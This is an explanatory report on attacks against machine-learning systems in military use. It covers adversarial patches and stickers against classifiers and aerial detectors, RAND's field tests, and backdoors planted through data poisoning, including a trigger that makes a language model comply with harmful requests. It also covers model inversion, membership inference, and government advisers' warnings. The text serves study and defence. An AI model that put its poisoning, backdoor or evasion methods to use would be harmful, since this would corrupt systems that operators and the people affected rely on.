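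Road signs are a harder test because they stand outdoors and cars approach them from changing distances. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked stop signs. They photographed real signs in varying conditions, added simulated changes, and calculated black and white stickers that would pass for graffiti. With the stickers on, their classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions they tried, between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car approaching from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour, and the classifier gave the same wrong answer in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second classifier misread the sign as a different speed limit in 80% of the positions and 87.5% of the frames.

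The researchers got these high rates on two classifiers they had built themselves and whose weights they knew. They also cut the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. When they cropped roughly at random instead, one classifier gave the intended wrong answer only 70% of the time and the other only 60%, though both were still wrong at least 90% of the time.

An attacker has to make glasses or stickers for one particular face or sign, but Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printed patch that works next to almost anything. They designed it to work on average across random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, and did not try to make it subtle. One classifier gave "banana" a probability of 97% for a photograph of a banana on a table. After they laid the patch on the table, it gave "toaster" 99%. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much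 less effective. They think the patch works because classifiers trained to choose one label for a picture of several things learn to pick the most prominent, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

Someone can make such a patch once and share it online, and whoever prints it needs no knowledge of machine learning. Adversarial training against small changes may not stop such a patch. Brown and colleagues had less success with another company's phone app, where the patch had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

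### Classifiers and detectors

The networks in these demonstrations gave one label to a whole picture. Project Maven needed a detector, because a frame of drone video may contain a dozen vehicles. A detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each one and labels it. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector would report both the banana and a toaster beside it. The boxes also shift unpredictably, which should make a carefully calculated pattern less effective.

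For a few months in 2017, until new results in December, it seemed that detectors might be safe. Eykholt's group shared its data with Lu's group, which published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) in October. In December Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four people who had said in July that there was no need to worry, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, with both digital pictures and physical objects, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt's group reported in the same month that it had extended its own method to YOLO.

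### Patches seen from the air

None of these cameras was looking down from an aircraft. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) was probably the first study to suggest a patch as military camouflage against aerial detectors. It describes a pattern that hides a parked plane from YOLO and compares the pattern with a camouflage net. But *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) notes that the earlier study tested the pattern only by pasting it into image files. For the 2021 study, researchers printed patches and laid them on car roofs or on the ground around the cars, to stop a detector from finding the cars from above. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) says these patches tolerate changes in the atmosphere and over time, and proposes similar ones for aircraft.

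A conspicuous adversarial patch can reveal the object it is meant to hide. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), researchers pasted ten published patches onto satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches instead of the planes. It scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. A defender could run such a program alongside the ordinary detector. However, the researchers trained and tested it on the same ten patterns, so the score does not show that it would find new ones. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022), Wise and Plested limited how much the patch's colours stand out. They consider traditional camouflage impractical for hiding aircraft and other large mobile equipment from automatic detection.

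Even the newest tests use cameras at low altitude. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes trials with printed paper patches on and around parked and moving vehicles, in sun and shade. The cameras were about 40 metres up at one location and on a drone at about 60 metres at the other.

### What a real attacker needs

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against tiny perturbations, many of them justified on security grounds. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* which real attackers these defences would stop. They worked in the field themselves, and included Justin Gilmer, who had helped to create the toaster patch, and Ian Goodfellow.

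Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to do. A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. The most restricted attacker has to start from a given picture and change it so little that nobody could tell the two apart. Well over fifty papers had studied something close to this last case, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real example of it.

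"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) examines the examples that other papers had offered. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no mathematics and works in any light. At a checkpoint with a guard, a good prosthetic disguise works better than printed glasses because it also fools the guard. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets would do better to obscure the number plate than to alter it subtly, since a person may review the photograph.

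Gilmer and colleagues also described an attack that needs no perturbation, in which the attacker tries ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, as adversarial training does, make this attack easier. The group also attacked Mądry's digit network, which nobody had broken within the limits of its training. The network got every digit wrong when they altered only the background around the digit. Drawing a line across the picture in a random direction typically fooled it within about six tries.

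Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in the paper. He thought the number of mistakes a classifier makes matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and carry them over to other models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for a defence should then depend on how often an attacker is likely to be present. One defence he cited broke even if an attacker was present 7.1% of the time. Deliberately altered vehicles are probably much rarer than that in drone video, but the 7.1% figure treats all mistakes as equally bad, and missing an altered vehicle could do far more harm than miscounting a car.

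For a defence agency, Gilmer's argument casts more doubt on the defences than on the threat. An army that hides a vehicle has no reason to keep its changes small, so a classifier that resists only tiny perturbations may not help much. The point about the human guard is weaker here. Project Maven existed because analysts had no time to watch most of the video, and a trick that fools only the software is enough when nobody else is looking. Brown and colleagues had similarly argued that many commercial systems run without anyone checking each input, and that a person who notices a patch may take it for art.

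### RAND's test in the desert

The most detailed public assessment of military cases is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. It imagines a near-future search for a valuable enemy vehicle, in which software goes through camera images, radar images and intercepted communications. People check only what the software reports, so the enemy wants it to report nothing.

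The researchers first measured how much the enemy would gain from spying. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, which got 73% of unaltered pictures right, and attacked it with the gradient sign method, assuming the enemy had different amounts of inside knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
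| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Complete secrecy made a difference of only ten percentage points. This agrees with what Papernot and colleagues found on commercial services, but the test used only image files and a very simple classifier. RAND still advised the department to protect its model weights and training data, because an attacker must spend time and money to make up for whatever is missing.

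The researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with areas of desert and thick vegetation while a professional photographer filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. To give the attacker every advantage, they designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors. In image files, the patches cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches could cause errors at low altitude, such as a detector reporting two objects instead of one. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

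Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against a military aircraft filming from 25,000 feet up and 250 kilometres away, which rules out using one on anything that moves. A defender could also run several detectors tuned to different image sizes, since a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them.

They added that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the software would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That figure assumes 30 frames a second and, as a note in the study acknowledges, that each frame is an independent chance of detection. But successive frames of a video show nearly the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The software might miss the vehicle for minutes and then detect it for several seconds as the angle changes. That could still be enough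 to find it, but 3.3 seconds is not a reliable estimate of how long it would take.

Radar gave a similar result. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes and works at night and through vegetation. The researchers simulated small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots, on top of vehicles in radar images. The detector's score for both finding vehicles and naming their type fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56. Reflectors also attract attention, so they might prompt someone to send a camera to look.

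With intercepted speech, the software was easier to fool, but sophisticated methods had no clear advantage over simple ones. A program that identified speakers was right 82% of the time. A calculated perturbation too faint for people to notice reduced its accuracy to 70%, ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the calculated attack, which other researchers had designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. RAND also cited newer attacks that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through a loudspeaker, mostly in quiet rooms with the microphone beside it. It judged that attacks on speech systems could be approaching military usefulness.

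RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. The researchers could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published examples had been chosen because they worked best. They tested only one vehicle and one way of making patches, and they left out decoys and attacks through computer networks. Still, their tests are better evidence than the warnings on the other side. A 2019 Belfer Center report, for instance, listed the military among the five areas most immediately affected, and illustrated the danger with a few pieces of tape on a stop sign seen by a self-driving car. The sign was only a few metres from the car, so the example is weak evidence about vehicles seen from an aircraft.

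An intruder on the network who can change images between the sensor and the classifier avoids every obstacle in this section, because they are editing digital files, where the attacks work very well. RAND set this case aside partly because such an intruder could do more destructive things. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise considers ordinary cyber attacks on the software around a model often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker can get in. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

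### Camouflage and decoys

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that camouflage and disguises can deceive people too, so the problem is not unique to machine learning. A net or a barn roof hides a vehicle from both human analysts and software, and its user doesn't need to know which software the enemy has, whereas an adversarial patch works only against software, and possibly only some software. RAND found that the older methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

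A calculated pattern has an advantage where nets are impractical, such as on a plane that has to be ready to take off, but it may not keep that advantage for long. Once the defender knows about a pattern, retraining the classifier to resist it is usually easy, as the radar test showed. RAND compared this to the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the faster side gained. Noticing the pattern is difficult because software reports nothing when it misses a vehicle, so an analyst who checks only its reports will not find the error. RAND therefore recommended spot checks by people and comparisons between different sensors, since a printed patch does not work against radar.

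Decoys cause the opposite mistake, in which the software reports something that is not there. They waste missiles, or the time of the people who check each report. Defenders can learn from them more easily, because every false report provides an example to train on. A decoy good enough to fool an analyst will often fool a classifier too, without anyone calculating a perturbation.

### What is known from recent wars

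The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers and that, according to a Ukrainian official, Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Russian drones had found the copies and passed on their positions. The copies succeeded as traditional decoys, and the article does not suggest that a learned classifier was involved.

A closer match is the car tyres that Russia began laying on the wings of parked bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it difficult for many computer vision models to tell that the object was a plane, but did not say that they had saved a bomber from a missile. If the tyres do have this effect, they are a deliberate physical attack on learned classifiers of the kind that Gilmer's group expected, which is large, cheap and obvious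 to anyone who looks.

Both sides in that war also use small drones with software that can keep following a target after an operator has selected it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software's mistakes then matter more, because nobody can correct them in the last seconds. This task differs somewhat from those in the experiments above, since the software follows an object that a person has already identified.

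None of those experiments used a classifier in military service. RAND built its detectors from public or in-house collections of images, and it recommended that the department run similar tests on the models it uses. Those results would be the best evidence of how vulnerable fielded systems are, but a government has good reason to keep them secret. An army that found a working pattern would have just as much reason to keep it secret, because its opponent could retrain its models to resist it. The shortage of published cases is therefore weak evidence for or against the vulnerability of fielded systems.

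Machine-learning systems also fail when nobody is attacking them, so an investigator would have to rule out ordinary mistakes before blaming an opponent for a missed target. One of RAND's detectors often labelled the Jeep as a building when it had no patch on it. RAND also examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner, and nobody was trying to deceive it. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement.

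## How a model can be corrupted in training or reveal its data

In data poisoning, an opponent tampers with the training examples and can so decide in advance what the model will get wrong. Someone who makes an adversarial example instead looks for an input that a finished model gets wrong. Poisoning can happen long before the model enters service, at a company or university that the eventual user has never dealt with.

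Crude poisoning makes a model perform badly. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites earlier research in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data made a classifier get one category wrong 99% of the time. The paper points out that a test would probably reveal the problem, so nobody would put such a model into use. A backdoor, which IARPA calls a trojan, is harder to notice because the hidden behaviour stays dormant until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input.

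### How a backdoor gets into a model

IARPA explains the idea with road signs in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, the web page of its research programme on the problem. An attacker takes a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labels them "speed limit sign" and mixes them into the training examples. Engineers then train the network in the normal way, changing the weights θ to make the total error as small as possible:

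min over θ of [ Σ L(θ, x, y) + Σ L(θ, x′, y′) ]

L is the error on one picture. The sum over x and y covers the clean pictures with their correct labels, and the sum over x′ and y′ covers the marked stop signs with their false labels.

This calculation treats false labels the same as true ones. Calling every stop sign a speed limit sign would fit the pictures marked with a yellow square but cause errors on the many unmarked ones. The total error is lowest when the network recognises ordinary stop signs correctly and calls them speed limit signs only when the square is present. Once the network is in a self-driving car, anyone can make the car run through a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

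Normal testing misses the backdoor because ordinary test pictures do not show a stop sign with a yellow square. Collecting more pictures from the same source does not help. A tester who suspects a backdoor cannot read the trigger from the weights and has to guess it, though it could be any shape, colour or object.

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) explains that the attacker's trigger must be rare in normal use, or the model will misbehave often enough to make its users suspicious. The trigger can also be an everyday object that the attacker controls. In IARPA's example, a classifier separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but a backdoor makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

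Poisoning does not always require access to the training files, because agencies train some classifiers on material that their opponents produce. In his Belfer Center talk, Matheny described how hackers could mislead software that learns to recognise malicious programs. They send out a lot of malware that shares some feature, wait until the classifier relies on it, and then send the malware they care about without that feature. An army that knows drones are filming it could try something similar with its vehicles, although it could not choose the labels analysts give the pictures.

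### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues, at New York University, tested backdoors in a hypothetical scenario where a customer lacks the computing power to train a network. The customer sends a network design and training pictures to an outside company, which sends back the trained weights. The customer doesn't fully trust the company, so it accepts the network only if the network reaches a target accuracy on pictures the company has never seen. To plant a backdoor, a dishonest company must pass that test without adding neurons, because the customer has fixed the design.

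The first experiment used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. It tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. On ordinary digits, the corrupted network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly lower. On digits with the bright pixel, the corrupted network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

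The harder test used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs and Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | not tested |
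| Yellow square backdoor | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb backdoor | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower backdoor | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who looked only at average accuracy would have had little reason to reject any of these networks. The backdoors did make all three worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, by 12 percentage points in the case of the bomb. But a customer who pays someone else to do the training has no network without a backdoor to compare with, and low accuracy in one category can have many innocent causes.

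Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A test on one sign is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect triggers to work better on real objects than adversarial patches do. An attacker who plants a backdoor trains the network to respond to a chosen trigger, which can be a plain shape that cameras record well, whereas a patch designer has to find a pattern that fools the network through a camera. The trigger still has to be large enough to show up in the image, but a large tarpaulin in a single unusual colour might remain visible from well above the 30 metres at which RAND's printed patches stopped working.

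Defences against adversarial examples may not stop backdoors. Gu and colleagues regard an adversarial example as a bug in a network that no one has tampered with, whereas a network with a backdoor is working as networks are meant to, by recognising a property of the input and responding to it. They therefore expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples.

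### Public networks as a supply risk

A customer can also acquire a backdoor by downloading a network that someone else has trained. JASON considered the shortage of large labelled datasets perhaps the biggest obstacle to using neural networks, and described transfer learning as a common way to deal with it. In this method, engineers take a network trained on a large public dataset such as ImageNet, keep its early layers fixed, and retrain only the last few on their own smaller dataset. This works because the early layers detect simple features, such as edges, that occur in almost any picture.

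In January 2017, JASON advised the Defense Department that it could save effort by reusing public image networks. *BadNets*, published seven months later, showed that the layers an engineer leaves fixed when retraining such a network can contain a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues had found that their corrupted network for American traffic signs contained groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in the last of the layers that engineers normally keep when they adapt a network to a new task. To see what would happen to them, the researchers adapted the network to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might after downloading it. The Swedish data set divides signs into five categories instead of three. The researchers kept the early layers and retrained the final three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

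| Swedish network | Unmarked signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on a network with a backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Built on a network with a strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The user had trained only on clean pictures, yet the same neurons still responded to the trigger. On unmarked signs the corrupted network was slightly more accurate than the clean one, so a user comparing the two would have chosen the corrupted one. To strengthen the backdoor, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before offering the network for download. The 25% drop in accuracy they report in their summary comes from this version, which also did worse on unmarked signs.

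Retraining weakened the backdoor. In the American network it could make a stop sign register as a speed limit sign, but in the Swedish one it only made mistakes more common, and even the strengthened version left the network right on almost half the marked signs. Someone who plants a backdoor in a public network cannot know which categories a later user will add. This is more of a problem for an attacker who needs a specific wrong label than for one who wants to hide something, since an army that wants software to overlook a launcher does not mind which wrong label the launcher gets.

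An attacker could have planted such a network without much difficulty in 2017. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of trained networks, which listed 39 of them. An attacker could edit its wiki page to point to a different file, break into the server that held a file, or replace a file during an unencrypted download. Many entries included a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it, but 22 had none. The hash published for one popular network did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on that network mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the network's author had updated the file and forgotten to change the hash, but tampering would have produced the same mismatch. Scripts that converted these networks for use in other software could have spread a backdoor further.

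The 2017 paper "BadNets" recommended downloading neural networks only from trusted sources and asking the sites that host them to require digital signatures. A signature proves who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since. It offers no protection if the supplier planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained the network on poisoned data.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

IARPA's road sign example needs only a few false pictures. Gu and colleagues reported success when marked pictures made up 10% of the digits used for training, and 10% of a large collection would be a great many pictures. If an attacker always had to control a fixed share of the data, the largest models would be the hardest to corrupt because they train on the most data.

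Recent work on large language models suggests otherwise. These neural networks produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, and they learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. Souly's team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

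The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test this, they gave each trained model 300 pieces of text with and without the phrase and compared how unpredictable its output was.

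The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would control 0.1% of the data, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for this model. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

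The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which companies train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

These results make poisoning look much easier, but they do not demonstrate a complete attack on a model in service. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful backdoor might need more examples. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the fine-tuning companies normally do. They also studied text, and it would be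 much harder for an outsider to insert pictures into a collection of military drone video than to publish 250 web pages. The risk is greatest where an agency relies on a model that someone else trained on public data.

### A known vendor and a hidden saboteur

US defence and intelligence agencies have used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, since 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms prohibiting the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the company's exclusion in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), but a California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's criticism of the government.

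The company in the dispute, Anthropic, and its objections were publicly known. A government lawyer, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, described the worry that Anthropic would object to something the military was doing and "manipulate the software". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic has no access to its models once the military has installed them, and that the government conceded the models are no riskier in themselves than any other company's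 "black box" model.

A buyer who distrusts a known vendor can read its terms, negotiate and change supplier. Changing supplier does not help against a hidden saboteur, who may work inside a company the buyer trusts or may have poisoned web pages that several competing companies collected. The buyer then has to examine the model itself. A vendor could also plant a backdoor, and an ordinary accuracy test would be no better at finding it.

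### Recovering training data from a finished model

A model that nobody has tampered with can still reveal information about its training examples. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from face recognition networks. The attacker needs only a person's name and a network that returns a confidence value with each answer.

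Trying every possible picture would take far too long, since each one consisted of about 10,000 numbers. Fredrikson and colleagues looked instead for the picture x that solves

max over x of f(x)

where f(x) is the network's confidence that x shows the named person. The attacker starts with a picture that need not resemble anyone, calculates how a change to each pixel would affect the confidence, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. The gradient sign method uses the same kind of derivative to make a network wrong. Here the attacker uses it to find out what the network has learned to associate with a name.

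The search often took as little as 1.4 seconds, though more complex networks took 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers showed the resulting pictures to people recruited online and asked them to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three kinds of network, participants chose correctly more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled did so close to 95% of the time. Results for the other two were worse but still well above chance. Rounding the confidence values greatly weakened the attack, because small changes to the picture no longer changed those values. Fredrikson and colleagues had not tested whether an attacker could adapt to this.

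Model inversion works unusually well on faces because each category is a single person. For a category such as "truck", the method would at best produce a typical truck, not any photograph from the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied a different leak, membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a particular record tries to find out whether it was among the training examples.

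The attack works because models often respond differently to examples they were trained on, especially if they have partly memorised them. The attacker first trains several "shadow" models on similar data to imitate the target. Since the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, they can use the shadow models' responses to train a classifier to distinguish records a model was trained on from those it was not. They then apply this classifier to the target's responses.

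Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on models that Google's and Amazon's online services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Its median accuracy was 94% on Google's models and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack still reached 90% on Google's models when the shadow models were trained on entirely artificial data. On hospital records, its accuracy was more than 70%.

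For an intelligence agency, the answer "in" could be damaging. If a foreign government learned that a particular photograph of its missile was in the training data, it would know that the agency had obtained the photograph and might work out how. A face recognition system trained to find particular people could reveal who they are. Both attacks require access to the model. A secret system would normally prevent that, but a drone carrying the classifier can crash or be shot down over enemy territory. These experiments used small networks and commercial services, so they show that such leaks are possible but not how much a military classifier would reveal. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* reported that IARPA planned a programme called SAILS to counter both attacks.

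### Why a classifier may have to be classified

Matheny said in his Belfer Center talk that a classifier trained on classified data contains features of that data, which "really means that the classifier itself is classified". He called this awkward for anyone who wants to get the most use out of such tools. Only people with security clearance could handle the software, and only on approved computers. An agency could not freely install it in cheap drones that it expects to lose, share it with an ally or send it to a university for testing. The last restriction would particularly affect IARPA, which has no researchers of its own.

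Matheny hoped engineers would learn to train classifiers on encrypted data, which he thought would prevent both poisoning and the reconstruction of training data. Encryption could hide the examples from whoever trains the classifier, but it would not correct a false label attached before encryption.

JASON recommended retraining the top layers of a public network, a shortcut that can bring both problems into one system. If an agency does this with secret pictures, the lower layers may contain a backdoor planted by a stranger, and the upper layers may reveal something about the pictures. The agency then has to check the lower layers and guard the upper ones. If it trained the whole network itself, it would not have to trust a stranger's work, but it would need far more labelled pictures. Engineers turn to public networks because they are short of such pictures.

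## What defence and intelligence advisers warned of from 2016 to 2018

Between mid-2016 and the end of 2018, government advisers warned defence and intelligence officials that learned classifiers were easy to fool and hard to test. They based their warnings mainly on published university and company research, and in public they cited no attack on a military system. Most of the advisers also urged officials to use more of these classifiers.

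### The JASON study

The assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering commissioned the JASON study of January 2017 to find out how close science was to artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Only the last of his office's four questions concerned safety. In that question, the office mentioned the open letter on artificial intelligence that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed in 2015, and asked whether anyone could verify that such systems would do what their owners wanted.

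Seventeen people briefed the JASON panel on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. They included John Launchbury, director of DARPA's information technology office; Peter Norvig of Google; and scientists from the Army, Navy and Air Force research organisations. None of their talk titles mentioned security or attacks. All the briefings were unclassified, and nobody told the panel about systems the department was developing or buying. JASON's warning therefore concerned neural networks in general rather than any military product.

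The JASON panel judged neural networks by what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability, and included "fragility" and "attackability" in the list. It also borrowed a scheme from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who wrote in 1990 that a technology begins as a craft, becomes a commercial product improved by trial and error, and only later becomes professional engineering based on science. JASON placed deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, early in the commercial stage. It called deep learning's weakness in the "ilities" a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone has to answer for mistakes.

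JASON also doubted that neural networks could mature in the way other software had. Engineers can write a network's code to normal professional standards, but they do not write its weights, which depend on the training examples, their order and the training procedure. Two networks trained for the same job will have different weights and probably give different answers on unusual inputs. Since nobody can read a network's rules from its weights, JASON concluded that the network's response to all possible inputs is "unknowable".

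Anyone who has a neural network can run it on a single input and see the answer, but testing cannot show how it will behave on all inputs. The number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has more than 7 million digits, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Ordinary image software has just as many possible inputs, but its programmers can often show from the code that a whole class of inputs will produce the same result. JASON knew of no established way to do this for a neural network.

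JASON's main illustration was an image of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon after a small change. JASON thought such a mistake might be acceptable in some commercial products but was "likely intolerable" in defence systems. It attributed the mistake to "pockets" of misclassified images, which it said will always exist. Goodfellow and colleagues had rejected that explanation in the paper from which JASON took the panda. JASON's explanation understates the danger, since an attacker would have to search for a small pocket but can reach in a single step the broad regions that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

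### What JASON recommended

JASON listed attackability last among eight qualities in the ninth of its eleven findings, and none of its six recommendations dealt only with attacks. In the second, it recommended that the department support a discipline of "AI engineering" to improve these "ilities". Most of the others called for more artificial intelligence. JASON wanted the department to invest in the fastest-moving areas, label and keep its own data for research, give researchers central computing facilities and consider special chips for small devices. It advised only modest spending on artificial general intelligence. In an account of the study published the same month, the Federation of American Scientists described validation as a major obstacle and also reported the call for continued investment.

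JASON suggested using a neural network as one part of a hybrid system, with other parts that supervise it and that engineers can test in the usual way. One of its examples was AlphaGo, in which a network quickly estimates how good a position is and a conventional search program explores the possible moves. The rules of Go are fixed and complete, so the search program can work out exactly which positions a move leads to. Drone video has no comparable rules. A supervising program could reject a report of a ship in the desert, but it could not easily tell a real lorry from a disguised missile launcher.

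JASON's advice on testing was more useful. It said that testers should look for unexpected weaknesses outside the expected range of inputs, and that the department should be able to change a system quickly because nobody can foresee every serious mistake.

### Warnings from research officials

In October 2016, three months before JASON reported, the White House's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published a national plan for artificial intelligence research. Safety and security was one of the plan's seven strategies. The plan listed adversarial machine learning as a research topic and gave contaminated training data and disguises that fool face recognition as examples. Matheny, IARPA's director, helped write it. He said in the Belfer Center conversation at Harvard that the plan still guided agencies' investment decisions under the next president.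 His statement is direct testimony that the concern influenced research spending, though he had an interest in the plan's success.

Launchbury gave JASON a talk called "A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence" and published slides under the same title in 2017. He described a first wave of programs that followed handwritten rules and a second wave that learned from data, and hoped for a third that would understand context. He considered second-wave systems impressive on average but unreliable in any single case. The Congressional Research Service reproduced one of his examples, a photograph of a small child with a toothbrush that a program had captioned "A young boy is holding a baseball bat". It also quoted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, who said that when such a system is wrong, "it's wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong".

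The captioning program's baseball bat mistake was accidental, and Launchbury treated deliberate deception as one weakness among several. The difference matters for research funding because more varied training pictures should make accidental mistakes rarer, but they do little against an attacker who calculates a perturbation for the improved network.

Matheny was more specific about what deception could mean in war. His Harvard talk can be dated to the winter of 2017–18 because he mentioned the new National Security Strategy, which the White House published on 18 December 2017, and his host described a remark Vladimir Putin had made in September as having come "this fall".

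The host, Eric Rosenbach, who had been the Pentagon's chief of staff until January 2017, asked about using artificial intelligence to kill terrorists. Matheny answered that existing tools were generally not robust to spoofing and misinformation, so he was "a long ways off" from being comfortable with much automation in targeting or weapons decisions. He worried more about "digital Flubber", his term for a machine that does the wrong thing because its programmers made errors or its sensors supplied bad data, than about a machine that rebels, as in the *Terminator* films. He expected the "machine deception arms race" to keep researchers and policymakers busy for the next decade.

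### Two workshops for the intelligence agencies

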